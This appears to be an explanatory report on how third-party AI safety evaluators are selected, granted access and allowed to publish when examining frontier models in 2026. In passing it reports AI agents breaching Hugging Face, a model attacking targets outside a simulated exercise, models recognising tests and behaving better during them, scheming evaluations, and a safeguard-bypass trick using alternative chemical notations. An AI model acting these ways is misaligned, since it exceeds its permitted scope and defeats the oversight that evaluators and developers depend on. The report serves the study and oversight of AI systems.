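# How third-party AI safety evaluators are selected and matched with developers

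## What does a third-party evaluator do, and what makes a good match?

Third-party AI safety evaluators are organisations that examine AI models, or the safety practices behind them, and are separate from the companies that build the models. Most of their work concerns "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators look for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, for behaviour the developer did not intend, and for gaps in the safeguards against both.

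Demand for this work rose in 2026. In September, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document voluntarily pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge does not specify which evaluator will examine which company. Matching is how a particular evaluator comes to examine a particular developer or model. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

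*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. "Verification" confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers both. An "audit" is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

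### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies the model. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why outsiders should not rely on these tests alone. The people who built a model tend to share assumptions about it, and they cannot foresee every use. The company also competes on speed, so its safety team is under pressure to narrow the questions or sign off early to meet a release date.

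Publishing more would solve only part of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read that material in confidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Readers can't check the facts behind the conclusion and have to trust the evaluator, so they have good reason to ask how the developer chose that evaluator.

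Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found problems developers then fixed. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators and have a stake in the field's growth, but developers report similar cases. We can't tell from these cases how many problems the evaluators missed.

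A good result also cannot certify a model as safe. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it took its present name in February 2025, that the science was too young for that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has since told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators now also worry about models that recognise a test and behave better during it.

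### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Non-profits do much of the best-known work. Commercial firms include the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is arranging to evaluate Anthropic's models. Government institutes can draw on secret information about threats, although Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists. Academics work on the methods themselves and often criticise them. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

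Five names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures what AI systems can do on their own over long tasks, and reviews developers' assessments of risk.
- Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions; according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026.
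- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests whether models have knowledge that could help someone cause biological harm.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studies model behaviour and the tests that developers use to measure it; at OpenAI it will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, for autonomous action and for weak safeguards, and brings national-security expertise to the task.

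### Six jobs under one name

People use "evaluation" to mean at least six jobs. These jobs call for different skills, so an evaluator who is right for one may be useless for another.

The most familiar job is testing for a dangerous capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's "time horizon" measurement, which estimates how long a task the model can complete, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The evaluator needs to know the subject, here virology, and how to get the best performance out of a model with prompts, tools or extra training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, says people with both skills remain scarce. Access matters as much as these skills, because a released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could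 do without its safeguards. OpenAI therefore gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without these protections.

Attacking safeguards, often called red teaming, requires nearly the opposite access, with the model's protections switched on as they would be for a user. Subject knowledge helps here too. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a tester who knows alternative notations for chemical compounds, which may get past a safeguard that recognises the usual names. Developers can also invite attacks on their internal defences. Buck Shlegeris cites an exercise in which the researcher David Rein attacked Anthropic's monitors, the systems that watch for bad behaviour by its models. Such attacks can prove that a defence has a weakness, but they may fail only because the attacker lacked skill or imagination.

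Sometimes the evaluator reviews the developer's methods without running any tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. OpenAI instead shared its procedure and results with outside reviewers over several weeks, and changed the final procedure after their comments. Reviewers need to understand experimental design and the risk in question, and they need documents more than access to the model. They can spot a badly chosen test, but they will usually miss mistakes in how it was run.

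An auditor checks claims or practices against a stated standard. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were instead informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, without the access that a proper evaluation needed, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect a release. METR's later work is closer to an audit. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR could draw on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. For an earlier Anthropic report, METR also interviewed key employees. Such reviews need people who can follow a long argument and find the weak step in it. The standards are thin and accreditation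 of auditors is at an early stage, so a reviewer today mostly judges whether the developer's reasoning holds.

Investigating an incident is closer to forensic work. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. The records were so large that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Investigators need to see logs and talk to staff soon after the event, which favours an evaluator with people to spare.

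Finally, an evaluator can work embedded in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters. OpenAI announced four embedded assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late for dangers that arise while the company trains it or uses it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the argument fits the Hugging Face breach, which Apollo traces to a stage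 of development well before the final version.

Buck Shlegeris divides this work into generating facts, as in a capability test, and analysing evidence, as in a review of a risk report. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills are so different and security testers, for instance, would gain little from working alongside the people who write the overall assessment. Although METR does both, the distinction suggests that a developer should decide what question it wants answered before looking for an evaluator, and that a large question may need more than one evaluator.

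### Four conditions of a good match

In a good match, the evaluator has the expertise to answer the question, is independent of the developer, can get the access it needs, and has enough staff and time. Anthropic's own criteria overlap with these. Anthropic asks for expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also asks for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the other two criteria as sufficient access, including to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish. Freedom to publish is part of independence, since an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to speak is not fully independent of it.

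Anthropic's list leaves out staff and time, which evaluators often run short of. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release in September 2026, but received four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The AI Security Institute once estimated that even a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that the deepest tests take several weeks. SecureBio had the right knowledge, but by either estimate it had too little time to use it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

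An evaluator's expertise and independence depend at least partly on the evaluator itself, but the developer largely controls how much access and time it gets. A developer can therefore choose an excellent evaluator and still produce a poor match by giving it too little of either.

### Where the conditions pull apart

The clearest conflict is between expertise and independence. The people who know frontier models best have often worked at the companies that build them, and may still own shares in those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people under review. METR's disclosures support his point. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with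 such staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models, and it acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

Evaluators from outside the small circle of AI safety researchers can have other ties to developers. Accenture, for example, has a separate business deal with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to other firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some specialist evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An evaluator with no ties would be hard to find and might know too little to do the job, so whoever selects one has to decide which ties are acceptable for that job.

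Access strains independence in another way, because the more an evaluator's work depends on seeing a company's internal systems, the more the evaluator loses if the company revokes access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood largely avoids this problem because it depends little on official relationships with developers. Few embedded evaluators could say the same, since their work requires access.

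Organisations that can protect sensitive material are also more likely to get access. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show they can handle such material before they receive it, which is reasonable when a leak could expose a dangerous model or a trade secret. But this requirement puts small specialist groups at a disadvantage, however good their science. Even METR, a leading evaluator, has been attacked. It disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

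More funding eases the staff shortage only slowly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity take years to train. Apollo Research argues that evaluators can make better use of scarce specialists in scheming by pooling them and spreading their work across several developers. It concedes that each developer will still understand its own training runs far better than any outsider, and that pooling works only if such reviews become routine across the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose subcontracting and consortia for cases where no single organisation covers the whole subject. Anthropic already divides the work to a modest extent, with SecureBio reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

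## How do developers and evaluators find each other today?

Usually, a developer that wants an outside evaluation of a model approaches an organisation it already knows and settles the terms in private. An evaluator can also offer its services or answer a developer's call for proposals, and government institutes make their own arrangements with developers. In every case, the developer can withdraw at any point before it signs an agreement.

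### When developers want an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes how its member companies decide whether to bring in an outside assessor. It includes practices that members have only considered as well as ones they use, so any one company may not follow them all. The Forum gives three reasons for using an outside assessor: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

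Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator can rerun a test, most often one whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. It can examine whether a test measures the right thing, for instance whether a set of biology questions measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It can also check the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

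The Frontier Model Forum calls evidence robust if it holds up when someone tests the model by a different method. Evaluators choose their own tests, as METR does for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research does for scheming, or they attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum also accepts the developer's own staff for some of this work if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, so a company could follow this part of the advice without hiring an outside evaluator.

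Supplementation fills a gap in the developer's knowledge or staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built one of its new biology tests on unpublished data from Velocity Bio, which produces laboratory data for drug discovery. The company also surveyed 14 outside experts to help set a threshold for the test. OpenAI ran the test and interpreted the result itself. Such help can improve a developer's own evaluation but doesn't make it independent.

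The Forum believes that how much outside work a developer needs depends partly on how close the model is to a dangerous level of capability. A limited check may be enough for a model far below that level, while a model near or above it may also need independent tests. But developers mostly judge this distance with their own tests. If those tests underestimate a model, the developer may also bring in too few outsiders to notice the error.

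The Forum wants evaluators to have sound methods, knowledge of the risk in question and the security to protect what they see. It also asks for independence, mainly of judgement and method. Unlike Anthropic, it sets no rule against evaluators owning shares in the company they evaluate.

### OpenAI's three forms of external testing

OpenAI groups its external testing by what the third parties do. Some organisations run their own tests, as METR and SecureBio did for GPT-5. Others review OpenAI's methods, as some did for gpt-oss.

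In the remaining form, which OpenAI calls "subject-matter expert probing", the company recruits individual specialists. It gave a panel of experts "helpful-only" versions of the models behind ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These versions answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to carrying out the work.

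Each form draws on a different pool of evaluators. An organisation that runs its own tests must already have built them, which can take years, whereas a member of an expert panel needs only knowledge of the subject and some time. Panels are therefore the easiest to recruit for. They are also the least independent, because the experts answer surveys and OpenAI decides what their answers mean for the release.

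### From invitation to contract

OpenAI has published more than most developers about what happens after a developer invites an evaluator. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement so that OpenAI can share confidential material. By default, it then gets models that are ready or nearly ready for release. OpenAI grants deeper access when the question requires it and the evaluator can meet strict security conditions.

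OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, directly or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline on principle. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

The terms on publication are more restrictive. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the evaluator may use its results for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. It must leave out OpenAI's confidential information and get written approval before it publishes. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the released clause doesn't say it can refuse approval only on those grounds.

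"Confidential information" includes the evaluator's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract, so evaluators can't easily compare what each has agreed to. It also includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator found a serious fault in a model and OpenAI then decided not to release the model, the evaluator would need permission to describe the fault. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

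These terms have affected published work. In its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. No other METR report on its website had needed such approval.

A separate report by the evaluator can tell readers more than a summary in a system card. OpenAI's summary of cybersecurity tests by Irregular, a security company, mentions previously unknown vulnerabilities affecting browsers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the browser test ran without the content sandbox, a layer of protection that browsers normally have, so the attack alone would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. Omitting this detail made OpenAI's model look more dangerous, so the company had little to gain by leaving it out, but readers needed it to judge the result.

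### Renewals, offers and calls for proposals

Developers give much of the work to evaluators they have used before. OpenAI says its work with four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards built on "longstanding relationships". It argues that, over several releases, testers learn its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks. Earlier work can also lead to a larger role. Anthropic had used METR for several reviews of its risk reports before it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to deepen years of work with outside evaluators.

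Renewal saves time for both sides but makes entry harder for newcomers, who have no experience with the developer's systems and can't get it without a first job.

A newcomer can instead offer its services to developers. METR came close to doing this publicly in 2024, when it wrote on its website that evaluators should have formal arrangements with developers, that it had none yet, and that it was keen to take more steps towards them. Developers had given it some non-public access but no lasting commitment.

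Evaluators can also build a reputation by testing released models, which they can do without an invitation, as any customer can. But they test these models with safeguards on, and only after the release decision. OpenAI lets organisations apply for trusted access to Astra's more sensitive abilities for defensive cybersecurity, and runs a similar programme for biology research. Its account of external testing does not describe an equivalent process for safety evaluators who want to examine a model before release.

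In a funding call, the developer sets a topic, publicly invites proposals and funds the ones it selects. Unlike an invitation or a renewal, a call lets organisations the developer has never heard of put themselves forward. However, a grant to build a test doesn't guarantee the right to run it on an unreleased model.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the developer or the evaluator made first contact. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic said it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, about their becoming evaluators, but it did not say who had approached whom.

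### Agreements with government institutes

Government institutes work with developers through voluntary agreements rather than by competing for contracts. They are well placed to test in classified areas. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside help particularly useful in these areas because a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise.

At first, it was unclear what AI companies had agreed to. The British government and the news outlet Politico both reported that the companies had promised the UK institute access to models before release. AI Lab Watch suspected in a 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, that these reports were mistaken. It traced them to a session on safety testing at the UK's AI safety summit, whose published record contained no specific commitments. At the time, the companies had not clarified what they had promised or what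 they were doing.

By 2026 this access was producing detailed results. The AI Security Institute built a new test for Astra after other models had tried to plant malicious code in real open-source projects. It placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, the institute could not tell how well these results would apply to real systems. OpenAI published the results with that caveat.

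The agreements have not given the institute enough time to finish testing two models before OpenAI released them. It could not complete some of its tests of whether monitoring systems would catch misbehaviour by Astra. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar case with an earlier model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify the final version.

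Transformer credits OpenAI and other companies for letting the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. But it objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word on whether GPT-5.5 was safe, which it considers unacceptable now that models pose real risks to national security. The GPT-5.5 case supports the narrower point that access before release is much less useful if the evaluator can't check the version the company releases.

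### Which names recur

The table lists the evaluators of OpenAI's Astra and of two Anthropic risk reports from 2026. It covers only these two developers, so it doesn't show how often Google, Meta or xAI name their evaluators.

| Subject | Evaluator | Risk examined | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biological capabilities and safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
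| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment, and how well monitoring works | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in outside content | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms, unnamed | Attempts to bypass safeguards | Longstanding relationships and experience with OpenAI's models |
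| Anthropic, risk report of February 2026 | METR | Automated AI research | General criteria, including expertise and independence |
| Anthropic, risk report of August 2026 | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | General criteria, including expertise and independence |

OpenAI describes what most of its named evaluators specialise in, but not why it chose them over others. It explains its relationship only with the four firms it doesn't name. It reports that none of the four got past the safeguards in a way that met its criteria for a serious failure. That result is hard to assess because readers don't know who the testers were or how long they spent testing.

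Developers repeatedly work with the same few evaluators. SecureBio, which worked for both developers in the table, also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Astra, Apollo Research had examined OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular had tested GPT-5. METR has worked on GPT-4, Claude 2, GPT-5 and Anthropic's risk reports.

Developers return to the same evaluators partly because the field is small and experience is valuable. Repetition also makes results easier to compare, since Irregular could run the same challenges on Astra and its predecessor. But a small group of evaluators may share blind spots, and the Forum values outsiders because different methods can reveal risks that the usual tests miss.

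But evaluators don't always return. METR tested GPT-5 but is not among the evaluators whose Astra results OpenAI published. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never asked, METR declined or the two ran out of time.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, AI Lab Watch complained that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had regular access to models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, under an earlier name, but seemed to have had no special access since. AI Lab Watch found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities. In that case, Google DeepMind had apparently given the UK institute access to Gemini models, but with their safety training in place and without permission to retrain them. Google did not identify the outside groups that tested those models.

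The companies used outside red-teamers at the time, but AI Lab Watch did not accept this as a substitute for specialist evaluators. It roughly estimated that a typical red-teamer was a subject expert who spent about 10 hours looking for dangerous behaviour, while a specialist evaluator brought tests that had taken about 10,000 hours to develop.

The companies' reasons were hard to establish. Anthropic had said working with METR required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. A reader of the post also described a conversation in which an employee of one of the companies called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. This anonymous, secondhand remark is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's explanation.

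The complaint no longer applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Several specialist organisations tested Astra before its release, and SecureBio received a helpful-only version. Apollo could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal deception that the final answer hides. Evaluators can also publish more of their findings, including results that embarrass the developer.

The companies' control over the arrangement has changed less. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the testing time was short and partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

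### The case for voluntary pairing

Voluntary pairing can be fast, because a developer that already has terms with an evaluator can share a new model without a tender or a lengthy selection process. This speed matters when testing lasts only a few days, as it did with Astra. But developers choose the release date, and a slower way of choosing evaluators would be much less of a problem if they left more time for evaluation.

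Trust is a better argument for using familiar evaluators. OpenAI told the four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary user would not learn. It would be reluctant to share this with strangers, and evaluators that know a system well can probably find subtler faults in it. Familiar evaluators have also reported critical findings, as the AI Security Institute did after testing Astra. This is some evidence against the suspicion that developers invite only evaluators who will flatter them, although it doesn't show what uninvited evaluators would have found.

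Developers have a legitimate security reason to turn some evaluators away. AI Lab Watch, which wanted much more outside testing, acknowledged that sharing an unreleased model raises the risk of leaks about its abilities or release date. Requiring a developer to admit every applicant would create a serious risk with a model like Astra.

These arguments don't address the objection that a developer can decline any offer without giving a reason. Outsiders can't tell whether a refusal reflects poor security, weak methods, a full schedule or fear of what the evaluator might find. System cards list the evaluators who took part, but not others who were willing to. The White House pledge of September 2026 does little to change this, because a company can refuse any particular evaluator and still keep its promise to work with one.

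Developers could meet part of the objection and still choose their evaluators by publishing how many offers they declined before each release and the general reason for each refusal, such as security or lack of time. This would reveal nothing about the model, and evaluators could dispute a reason they believed to be false. But it would not expose a developer that avoids awkward evaluators by never talking to them, or help an evaluator the developer had turned down.

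## What did the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 settle?

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Their chief executives had promised these evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has given that access to one organisation, METR, along with the right to publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI signed four narrower agreements, each covering a particular question and the parts of its systems it chose to open.

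The agreements showed that a developer can let outside evaluators into its internal systems and give up its veto over their conclusions. But both companies still choose their evaluators, and either could offer the next one less access or independence.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

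Most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which would require the US government to exempt them from competition law. He also wanted democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, so he committed the company to that at once.

He gave METR as an example of an evaluator that could have a desk, an entry pass, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Evaluators could talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. On the day of the pledge, Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

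Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed with Amodei about the pace of development and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered "Dario is right" but did not promise to bring in evaluators.

Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", The Indian Express reported. OpenAI also wanted the developer and the assessor to agree on scope and access before testing began. This condition already allowed a narrower arrangement than Altman had promised, because employees who study risk can usually follow a problem from one system to another.

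On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but it contains no rules on how evaluators should carry out their reviews. A signatory could therefore keep its promise with a much more limited review than the one Altman had offered.

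### Faculty comes first, without terms

Anthropic also chose its first embedded evaluator in September, the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, which Accenture bought in 2026, is leading the work. It is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

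When Anthropic made the announcement, it and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. The two companies already ran a joint business group, so Anthropic picked a commercial partner before telling the public what the job involved. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

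Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase, but says that in the long run the government or a dedicated fund should pay for this work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

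### The argument over publication

Amodei's promise let Anthropic remove sensitive information, but in October the companies and the evaluators were still negotiating what counted as sensitive. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter, Anthropic had changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

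These people spoke anonymously, and both companies disputed their account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that with new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together.

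OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But OpenAI had recently agreed stricter terms with METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

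The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would reduce the risk of leaks, but employees may speak less freely when a colleague is watching. A ban on working for two developers would shrink the already small pool of evaluators, because METR could serve Anthropic or OpenAI but not both. It would also prevent the sharing of specialists between developers that Apollo Research recommends.

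Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model are valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model misbehaves. A person with experience of past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

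On 14 October METR proposed its own terms. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, CNA reported. Developers could still withhold some information under these terms, as long as readers could see where it was missing. In an open letter in September, evaluators had already demanded control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

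### Anthropic's requirements and tiers

Anthropic published its own terms the next day, along with its four requirements for an evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The independence requirement covers shareholdings and also bars an evaluator from depending on Anthropic financially or operationally.

Anthropic does not give every evaluator the same access or the same freedom to publish. It is building three tiers.

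In the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, is in this tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once SecureBio finishes reviewing the August 2026 report.

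Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly. Anthropic has not named any evaluators in this tier.

The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with publication rights much like those of the second. METR is its only member. Anthropic has not publicly assigned Faculty to a tier, but it says that all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, therefore has less access than METR, which Anthropic announced a month later.

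Anthropic starts newer partners with less access so that it can check whether they keep secrets and have enough skill and staff, which is a sensible precaution with an untested organisation. But a first-tier evaluator lacks the freedom to publish that Anthropic itself lists as a requirement. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers can't be sure that Anthropic would have approved a harsher one. SecureBio also needs Anthropic's good opinion to move up a tier, which gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel while Anthropic is judging it.

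The tiers give newcomers a visible route from a small job to a large one, which they lacked under purely informal arrangements. They would help newcomers more if Anthropic published what an evaluator must do to advance and how long the decision takes.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

The six METR employees at Anthropic can learn from its internal systems. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff may also share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

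Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. It fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review when they really matter to an assessment, so Anthropic decides whether METR's reason for asking is good enough.

METR may publish its views on the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

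This is a stronger position than METR had a few weeks earlier. In September it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a new Anthropic model. METR worked unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can only cut material that fits a category it defined before it knew what METR would find. METR's right to criticise redactions also gives Anthropic a reason to avoid unreasonable ones, although readers can't judge who is right because they never see the redacted material.

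METR accepted limits in return. The six employees work under binding agreements and don't share what they learn with their own colleagues, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets without forbidding METR to work for a competitor, so other METR staff can work at OpenAI. But it also prevents METR colleagues outside the team from checking its work against the original evidence.

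Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas regulators send bank examiners. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because METR grew out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has ties.

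Another difference is size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with long-established procedures. Employee-level access also gives the six evaluators an employee's volume of documents to read, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Krell has no inside knowledge of the team's workload, but his point is plausible. He would still rather have the six than nobody, and he suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

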